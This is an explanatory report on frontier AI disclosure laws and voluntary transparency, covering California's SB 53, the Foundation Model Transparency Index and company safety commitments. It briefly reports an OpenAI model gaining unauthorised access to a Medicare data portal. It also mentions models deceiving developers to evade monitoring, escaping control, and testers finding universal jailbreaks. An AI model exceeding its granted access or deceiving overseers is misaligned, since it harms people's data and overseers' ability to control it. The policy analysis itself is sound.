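# Transparency requirements for frontier AI: what developers must disclose, who can enforce it, and whether it makes AI safer

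## What can be disclosed about a frontier AI system, and to whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. It can write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. California's disclosure law, SB 53, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, train such models. These frontier developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and how they fail. Since 2024 the European Union, South Korea and three American states have passed laws requiring them to share some of that knowledge. The laws differ in who receives the information, who can check it and who can punish a company that withholds it.

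### From training data to release

Developers begin work on a model by gathering data. They crawl the web, license archives, pay people to write and grade examples, and generate more text with older models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, lists reasons why outsiders might want to know the sources. The data may contain child abuse material or text planted by an attacker, and its owners may never have agreed to its use. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats describing the data and opening it to inspection as separate levels of transparency. A description covers the data's sources, size and processing. Access can range from a yes-or-no query about a single document to the whole collection.

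Training uses thousands of specialised chips to set the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. So a developer could disclose both how much computing power it used and how it protects the weights from theft, including by its own staff.

Developers can also disclose the results of testing. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, measure what the model can do in fields such as hacking or biology and try to break its safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. The scores mean little without details of how the tests were run. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose how long outside testers had, how much access they got, who paid them and what they were free to say afterwards.

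Many models go to work inside the company before the public sees them, and some never leave it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, are concerned with models that do privileged work there, such as writing training code, generating data for the next model or running safety research. Anthropic, for example, ran a 24-hour test for misaligned behaviour before it opened its Claude Mythos Preview model to wide internal use. Charnock and colleagues would put four questions to every developer first:

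- Which worrying behaviours does it monitor, and what would it do on seeing one?
- Where do its internal models differ in capability from its public ones?
- What safeguards surround the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

At release, the developer either keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, or publishes them for download. Published weights allow closer study of the model, though they don't reveal what went into the training data. After release, the developer can also disclose how many people use the model, what work they use it for, and what has gone wrong.

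### The documents and their readers

Most of this information travels in a few standard documents.

| Document | What it covers | Occasion | Usual recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the developer identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risk across its models | Standing policy | Public |
| System card (in SB 53, a transparency report) | Tests, risks and safeguards of one model | Release of the model | Public |
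| Training-data summary | Kinds and sources of data | Release of the model | Public |
| Incident report | A critical safety incident, as the particular law defines it | The incident | Regulator |
| Internal-use summary | Catastrophic risk from models in use inside the company | Every quarter, under SB 53 | Regulator |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

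A safety framework is largely a set of promises, some of which concern disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic's framework 90 percent for its commitment to share test results with the government, its staff and its board, and a summary with the public. The framework gets 50 percent on replication because it doesn't require any third party to repeat the tests.

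Public disclosure reaches researchers and reporters, but also rivals and attackers. Confidential disclosure may go only to a regulator, such as California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) or the European Commission's AI Office. It may also go to an evaluator the developer has chosen, such as the research group METR, which sees what the company agrees to show. Businesses that build products on a model also need to know its limits, and the EU AI Act entitles them to some information.

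### How disclosure could make AI safer

A disclosure reduces risk only if the developer produces true information, someone capable reads it, that reader has some way to act on it, and the developer then changes its behaviour.

Disclosure requirements can be too general to give people the information they need. AB 2013, a 2024 California law on training data, requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information. People who want to know whether their own records are included would need to query the dataset, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that lets them do this. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both touch on internal deployment, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies which facts a developer must disclose about it.

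Ensuring that the information is true is harder still, since outsiders usually can't tell. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models, but they think the temptation is weak because a published framework leaves a written record that regulators can later hold against the company. That record deters only if someone notices the understatement, and for internal models that person is likely to be an employee, a journalist with a source or an evaluator with access. Few rules provide for an independent check. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluation and verification outside the United States and China, of which ninety involve self-assessment and only thirty admit an independent third party. American food labels, a favourite model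 for AI transparency, are a poor precedent. Shen and colleagues recount that in 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and that the responsible agencies nonetheless stopped random sampling.

Someone also has to read what developers disclose. Ordinary users won't get through a long system card, just as American home buyers don't absorb the 50 disclosure forms that come with a federal home loan. Shen and colleagues therefore propose writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. Investors and business customers have the money to hire experts, but they are presumably more concerned with lawsuits and outages than with catastrophes. Government agencies have few AI specialists.

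What a reader can do with the information varies enormously:

- **Regulators** can fine a company or order changes, if a statute lets them. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an AI evaluation body in the survey by Schwab and colleagues, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds.
- **Attorneys general** can sue. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, so the likely route is California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.
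- **Courts** can order a company to comply, but under that same law a private plaintiff must have lost money because of the missing disclosure itself.
- **Customers and investors** can take their money elsewhere. This works only if a better alternative exists, and for training data there may be none, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get.
- **Employees** can report wrongdoing. Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, however, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law.
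- **Researchers and the press** can publish. They can't compel a company to hand over documents, and companies' terms of service have allowed them to ban researchers who probe for flaws.

A developer may respond to pressure by changing its paperwork and little else. After American food companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. Shen and colleagues expect AI developers to respond in similar ways, such as by publishing a data summary that reads "publicly available online content".

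Disclosure can lead to stronger safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that screen for misuse. The testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards across the board), and the companies used the results to strengthen their defences. The companies gave this access voluntarily, to specialists who worked in private. There was much less evidence about compulsory disclosure. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how the new European and Californian rules would affect risk management or actual harm.

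### "Trust but verify"

The California Report, published in June 2025, is the fullest official argument for building policy on disclosure. Governor Newsom asked for it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The report takes no position on any particular bill. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers describe their own systems, because they know them best, and outsiders get the means to check those descriptions.

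One argument for independently checking developers' claims comes from the history of other industries. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while paying for campaigns that cast doubt on the harm. Scientists at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that independent assessment could have brought the evidence to policymakers sooner.

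The parallel is imperfect. The tobacco industry was under a disclosure mandate from 1966, but it required only a single line on each packet, which the companies had lobbied to keep weak, so the wording of a mandate matters as much as its existence. Those companies were also hiding things they already knew, whereas an AI developer may not know what its model can do. Bommasani and colleagues accept this, and it is their main reason for wanting third-party evaluation on top of disclosure. They argue that thousands of outside testers, with more varied backgrounds and no commercial tie to the developer, will find things that its own staff miss. They propose legal protection for those testers, protection for whistleblowers and a government system for incident reports. They also expect verified disclosure to start a "race to the top" among developers, though this is more a prediction than a finding.

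### What disclosure costs

Developers have reasons to withhold information. Figures on how a company divides its computing power can reveal its research strategy, or a new model months before release. If they show a large shift towards automated AI research, they can also lead rivals to speed up their own work. A detailed account of a monitoring system helps an attacker get past it, and might help a misaligned model do the same. Running tests and writing reports takes staff time. Admitting to training on copyrighted books can also lead to a lawsuit, and Shen and colleagues think some developers may rationally prefer to break the disclosure rule and risk the smaller penalty.

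Perhaps the most awkward drawback of mandatory disclosure is that a company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason to search less hard. Charnock and colleagues list this among the risks of publishing details of internal governance. A duty to report test results therefore needs to come with a duty to run the tests.

Bommasani and colleagues answer several of the other objections. They believe the industry is still so opaque that it could disclose much more before any serious trade-off appears. Publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm. General descriptions of risk don't help attackers much, and specific flaws can be disclosed first to the people able to fix them. Companies also already produce much of the information for their own use. These answers are reasonable on cost and trade secrets, but they don't address companies' incentive not to look for problems.

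Developers can disclose somewhat more in confidence than in public. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing a high-level summary and giving the sensitive detail to regulators or trusted evaluators, and they note that companies tend to be more open with reviewers who promise to keep the results private. But according to the California Report, citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to spot harm from a technology, and none of them can see a confidential filing. Oversight then depends on a single recipient having the staff to understand the filing and the power to respond, and the public has little way of knowing whether that recipient understood it or acted on it.

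### Where the law compels disclosure

Few governments compel frontier developers to disclose anything about risk. The EU does so through its AI Act, and in the United States the duties come from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to 김's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026), companies must assess and reduce risks and submit the results to the science minister, but only for systems that exceed 10^26 operations, use the most advanced technology and threaten broad, serious harm to life, safety or basic rights. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a grace period of at least a year, with most investigations and fines on hold, and VentureSquare's *The Basic AI Act* puts the maximum fine for defying the minister's orders at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. China had no single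 AI law when *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) surveyed it. It regulates public-facing services through several linked instruments, including labelling rules. The labels identify AI-generated content but don't disclose how the developer tested the system. Australia announced plans on 10 November 2026 for a regulator, independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a Medicare data portal, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). These plans are not yet law. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, including the EU and South Korea, fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority.

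## What companies disclose without being forced: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard of what AI companies publish about themselves and their models. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) lead it, with colleagues at MIT and Princeton. "Foundation model" is their term for a large model that serves many purposes, including some models much too small to count as frontier models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper that launched the project, aimed to track whether companies were becoming more or less open and to encourage them to share more. The researchers can't compel companies to answer or fine them, so the results show what companies disclose when the main sanction is a poor published score.

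### How a company wins a point

Each edition has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point or none on each. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The remaining 36 cover how people use the model and how the company deals with problems afterwards.

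The first indicator on the 2025 list covers how the developer gets its training data. The scoring notes list six methods: taking existing public datasets, crawling the web, reusing data from the company's own products, licensing data, having people create or annotate it, and generating it with other models. There is also a seventh category for anything else. A developer gets the point by making clear which methods it uses. Companies receive a two-sentence sample answer, and its second sentence rules out the methods the imaginary developer doesn't use.

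OpenAI submitted a passage from the system card for its o3 model that listed public information from the internet, information from third-party partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The scorers refused the point because the passage didn't state the exact methods, such as whether other models generated any of the data (Stanford CRFM, *OpenAI Transparency Report*). Google replied that it used "most of these industry methods" and gave examples, but it got no point either (Stanford CRFM, *Google Transparency Report*). Anthropic won the point with a passage from the Claude 4 system card (Stanford CRFM, *Anthropic Transparency Report*). That passage mentions a web crawler, data from third parties, labelling services and paid contractors, users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. It differs from OpenAI's by only a few phrases,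 so a point can depend on fairly small differences in wording.

A company can also earn some points by saying what it doesn't know. For example, if a cloud provider holds the energy figures, the developer gets the point for saying so and naming the provider.

For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. Since 2024 they have asked companies to submit reports. In 2025, seven of the 23 companies they approached did so: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers chose six of the others for their importance and compiled reports on them from official company documents, with help from an AI agent. For the average company, the agent found information that the human team had missed on 13 indicators, and missed information that the team had found on eight. The remaining companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, declined or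 didn't reply.

Two researchers then scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company, whether or not it had taken part, received its draft scores and had a week to give a first response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 19 indicators, and scores rose by almost ten points, though AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

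This right of reply protects companies from mistakes and gives them a reason to disclose more, but it doesn't test whether their answers are true. The researchers count only official company statements as evidence and exclude even accurate newspaper reports, so a company would presumably earn a point for a specific but false statement.

### The results

The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. The last figure appears as 40 in the 2025 paper's summary and as 41 on the index's website. IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. The table shows the 2025 results, with separate columns for the five indicators on a model's risks and the five on its safeguards.

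| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 | Who compiled the 2025 report | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company | 5 | 4 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | Company | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company | 3 | 4 |
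| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Researchers | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Researchers | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Researchers | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | New | Researchers | 0 | 0 |

Companies disclose least about the properties of their training data. They averaged 15 percent on the indicators for its size, languages, subject matter and availability to outsiders, and eight of the thirteen companies scored zero. They averaged 25 percent on data about how people use the models and 26 percent on computing power and its environmental impact.

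Only IBM and Writer stated how much computing power their final training run had used. The developers whose models probably used the most disclosed the least about it. Google said that exact figures, combined with other details, could help rivals and attackers work out its methods. Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27 of the index's 100 indicators. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted to be "extremely transparent". That December, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argued in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that companies already track how much computing power they use and should have to publish it.

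Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models can do, which also serve as advertising. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and only IBM released what an outsider would need to repeat those tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader can't tell how much of a good score comes from the model having seen the answers in training.

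Wan and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the companies' own choices. Copyright lawsuits give every developer a reason to hide its data sources, but IBM scored all 34 points on resources while Midjourney and Mistral scored none. Customers seem to matter too. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high, on average, as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it may want to know more about it. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad score but see little to gain from a very good one.

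### Did companies become less transparent?

The 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 is weak evidence for the researchers' headline, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, because the new edition measured different things in a different set of companies. Only nine indicators stayed the same. Another 55 are new, and the other 36 reword, split or merge old ones. Several also became stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

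The four new companies averaged about 22 points, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower and two scored much higher. On average, the nine companies' scores fell by five or six points, roughly a third of the fall in the overall average, and even this smaller fall reflects changes in the questions as well as in what companies disclosed.

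Scores also depend on who compiled the report. Reports compiled by the researchers scored about half as much as those compiled by companies, partly because only a company can add unpublished facts. Mistral's score fell from 55 in 2024, when it wrote its own report, to 18 in 2025, when it didn't. The 2025 score was also for a different kind of model, because Mistral's flagship was no longer one that anyone could download. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is harder to explain, because Meta submitted its own report both times. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and didn't disclose which behaviours it restricts in that model, though it had for Llama 2.

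The rise in scores in 2024 also calls for caution. The indicators hadn't changed since 2023, but companies were now filling in the reports, and each published new information on about 17 indicators on average. This was real disclosure, but some of the 2023 scores were presumably low because nobody had asked the companies for the information.

Cases where the same company answered the same question in both years are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it had used, but no longer the number. Wan and colleagues offer these as examples, without a total for the nine unchanged indicators, so they show that some important developers became more secretive on some points, but not how far the industry as a whole moved. The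 share of invited companies that sent a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), though the researchers had changed which companies they invited.

A further edition with the same indicators would help, but there doesn't seem to be one for 2026 yet. The December 2025 results are the latest on Stanford's site. The paper reporting them may be cited as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026), because the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that year. The researchers think European rules had little effect on the 2025 scores, because the Code of Practice came out after they had started work on the index and the EU could not yet impose penalties. They expect the EU's compulsory summaries of training data to raise scores next time.

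### What a high score means

One objection to the index is that it rewards disclosure rather than safety. A company could publish alarming test results, release the model anyway and still earn points for disclosing them. Anthropic made a narrower version of this objection when it refused to name the sources of its licensed data. It said that the sources were proprietary and that naming them "does not necessarily make the development more responsible".

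Wan and colleagues partly answer the objection with stricter indicators, which are meant to exclude disclosures that nobody could use. They also treat transparency as a means to other ends, such as better corporate governance, less harm to society and more competition. They offer the index as a measure of openness.

That is a reasonable defence, but it makes the overall ranking a poor guide to frontier safety, because every point counts the same. Disclosing the water used in training counts as much as disclosing a risk evaluation. Writer scored 72 and OpenAI 35, yet OpenAI earned more points on both risks and safeguards. Writer's lead came from other topics, such as computing power, where it earned all nine points and OpenAI none. Most of the high scorers' models are also far from the frontier. IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23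 computing operations for its 2024 model, less than a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53. Companies with less to fear from rivals and attackers can presumably disclose more at less risk.

The researchers have ties to industry. The Stanford centres behind the index have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer, and Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google after the team finalised the scores. The team discloses these ties and denies that they affected the results. Readers can check the scoring, since Stanford publishes each answer with the reason for its score.

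Some informative disclosures are also hard to score as yes or no. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse it had disrupted, including a surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, welcome such detail but want companies to think harder about who needs which information, and to report it in ways that allow comparison. Wallace works for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope advises it. The Partnership's review of 13 organisations, *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices*, found that public reporting on the effects of models had progressed unevenly, while developers were sharing more in private.

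### Promises to governments

Companies have also promised governments that they would be open. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, as the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* recounts. The commitments included improving testing and sharing information about potential harms. More companies joined later, bringing the total to sixteen. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* points out that no binding American rule required any of them to keep these commitments.

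*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on how far their public behaviour matched the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and the average in the published version was 54 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024.

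A low score here reflects how little a company disclosed, and the company may still guard its weights well. But an outsider can't distinguish such a company from one that has done nothing. Companies also didn't need to stay silent for security, since eight of the thirteen in the 2025 index described their protective measures, some for the first time because of the index.

In May 2024, at a summit on AI safety in Seoul, companies promised to set out how they would assess risks and the thresholds at which they would act. Google also promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and to be open about its risk assessments. Less than a year later, it let people use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without publishing a model card, Google's name for a system card. A spokesperson for its AI division, Google DeepMind, said on 2 April 2025 that the company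 had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published a card, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, put off the detailed technical report until after the 2.5 series became generally available, and the revised card of 9 May did the same. In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the documentation "meager" and complained that it lacked key results, such as those from red-teaming. Bankston thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them but held back the results until full release. Nobody outside the company could tell whether people were using an inadequately tested model or Google was only slow to publish.

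That August, British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust in a letter. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that they wanted the company to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, and to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release. The letter could embarrass the company but had no legal force.

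The definition mattered because Google was calling the model a "preview". That spring, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". Fortune noted that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's safety evaluation had identified some risks, which OpenAI had judged low enough for release. Without a binding definition, each company could decide for itself when its promise applied.

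## California's disclosure law, SB 53, and its successors in New York and Illinois

California was the first American state to turn promises like these into legal duties. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines "frontier model" and "release", terms that OpenAI and Google had interpreted for themselves in 2025. New York and Illinois have since copied most of the law.

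### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began, keep the means to shut a model down, assess its risks, put reasonable safeguards in place and have outside auditors check their work. They would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held developers liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

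Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Industry had also fought the bill. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition.

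SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the California Report came out, Wiener amended it to require companies to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the amendments would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into legal requirements.

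Legislators then amended the bill on 29 August and again on 5 September, after talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. A second California Legislature analysis and the San Francisco Public Press describe much of what it lost:

- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The July draft made companies report any theft of model weights that could lead to safety risks. The final law requires a report only if someone is hurt or killed.
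- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, which now covers only employees who work on critical safety risks.

Incident reports, which would have gone to the attorney general under an earlier version of the bill, now go to Cal OES. One amendment made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 casualties to 50.

A spokesperson for Wiener's office told the San Francisco Public Press that the office couldn't say who had made the individual edits to SB 53 or why. When an Assembly committee reviewed the rewritten bill on 11 September, its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Among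 the large developers, only Anthropic publicly supported it. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks instead, Google took no public position, and Meta set up a political fund to oppose regulation.

### Which companies and which risks

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts all the computing used to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages. Anyone who has started to train a model on that scale is a frontier developer, even if the model is unfinished. A frontier developer is classed as large if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. When the law was signed, the San Francisco Public Press listed five companies covered by it: Anthropic,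 OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The other disclosure duties and the penalty clause apply only to large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the law but couldn't be fined under it. The New York and Illinois laws keep this gap.

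The law also narrows its definition of catastrophic risk by limiting how the harm can occur. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or escapes the control of its developer or user. Dangerous medical advice given to thousands of people, one at a time, wouldn't qualify. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could readily find elsewhere and from lawful activity by the federal government.

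### What a company must publish

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics. It must describe how the company:

- draws on national and international standards
- sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applies safeguards when a model may reach them
- reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
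- uses outside evaluators
- decides when to update the framework
- protects unreleased model weights from theft
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure that staff carry all this out
- manages the risks of its own internal use, including a model that gets round oversight.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to each topic but doesn't prescribe the approach. For example, a developer must explain how it uses third parties to assess risk, but it doesn't have to hire any. It must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't prevent a developer from weakening its framework, and the 30-day allowance seems to let it act on the weaker version before anyone outside the company has seen it.

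A developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, no later than the day of its release. The requirements that apply to all frontier developers are easy to meet: the report must give a web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in an ordinary system card.

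These rules would have made Google's and OpenAI's 2025 arguments harder to defend. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, so a public release would normally count even if the company called it a "preview". The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a company could try to argue that a preview falls under this exception. Whether a model is a frontier model now depends on how much computation was used to train it instead of on the company's opinion, although usually only the company knows that figure.

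Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see unredacted plans, but SB 53 gives no official a right to inspect the unredacted documents. The attorney general could presumably still seek them as evidence in a lawsuit.

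The ban covers a company's materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest and reasonable mistake in a risk assessment is lawful. This is sensible for such an uncertain science, but it means the state would need to know something about how the company reached its conclusion, as well as whether the conclusion was right.

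### What a company must tell the state in confidence

Large developers send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. Only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. The law recognises four kinds:

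- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

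Three of these four definitions require actual harm, so a serious security failure can fall outside the reporting requirement, as the breach at the AI platform Hugging Face did. A report made only after someone is hurt comes too late to help the authorities prevent the injury. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told the San Francisco Public Press that the theft of a model's weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" in itself. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, explained that a thief with full control of a model can remove its safeguards through further training.

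An initial report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES must review only those reported by developers. The agency may pass reports to legislators, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies after weighing the risks to secrecy and security.

Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Both summaries must be anonymised and aggregated. The law covers so few companies that even a small detail could identify one, so the summaries may contain little more than totals.

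### Holding a company to its own words

A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, which could matter a lot if a company ignored a safeguard for months. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a single maximum penalty would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

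SB 53 fines companies for disclosure failures and broken commitments, not for causing a catastrophe. The San Francisco Public Press divided the maximum fine of $1 million by 50 casualties to get $20,000 per life, which is misleading for that reason. Victims would have to rely on other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, so the state can now sue over promises that used to be enforced mainly through public embarrassment. But each company decides what to promise. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until an outside laboratory has tested the model's safeguards, while a rival promises only to "apply mitigations appropriate to the risk". If both release such a model after internal tests alone, the first has clearly broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. The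 more precise promise creates more legal risk, so a company's lawyers have a reason to ask for vaguer wording.

A framework that skipped one of the ten required topics wouldn't comply with SB 53, and the attorney general could argue that a few empty sentences don't "describe" an approach. The 30-day rule also requires a company to explain publicly why it replaced a firm commitment with a soft one. But the law sets no minimum level of detail, and a company whose first framework is vague has no firm commitments to weaken, so it never has to give that explanation.

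The case for accepting this weakness is that legislators don't know enough to write better rules. Even the free-market American Enterprise Institute supports mandated transparency. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Woodside describes the disclosure requirements as "evidence-generating policy" that can guide later regulation. That works only if the frameworks and reports contain evidence, so vague ones are a concern even if nobody ever sues.

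### New York and Illinois

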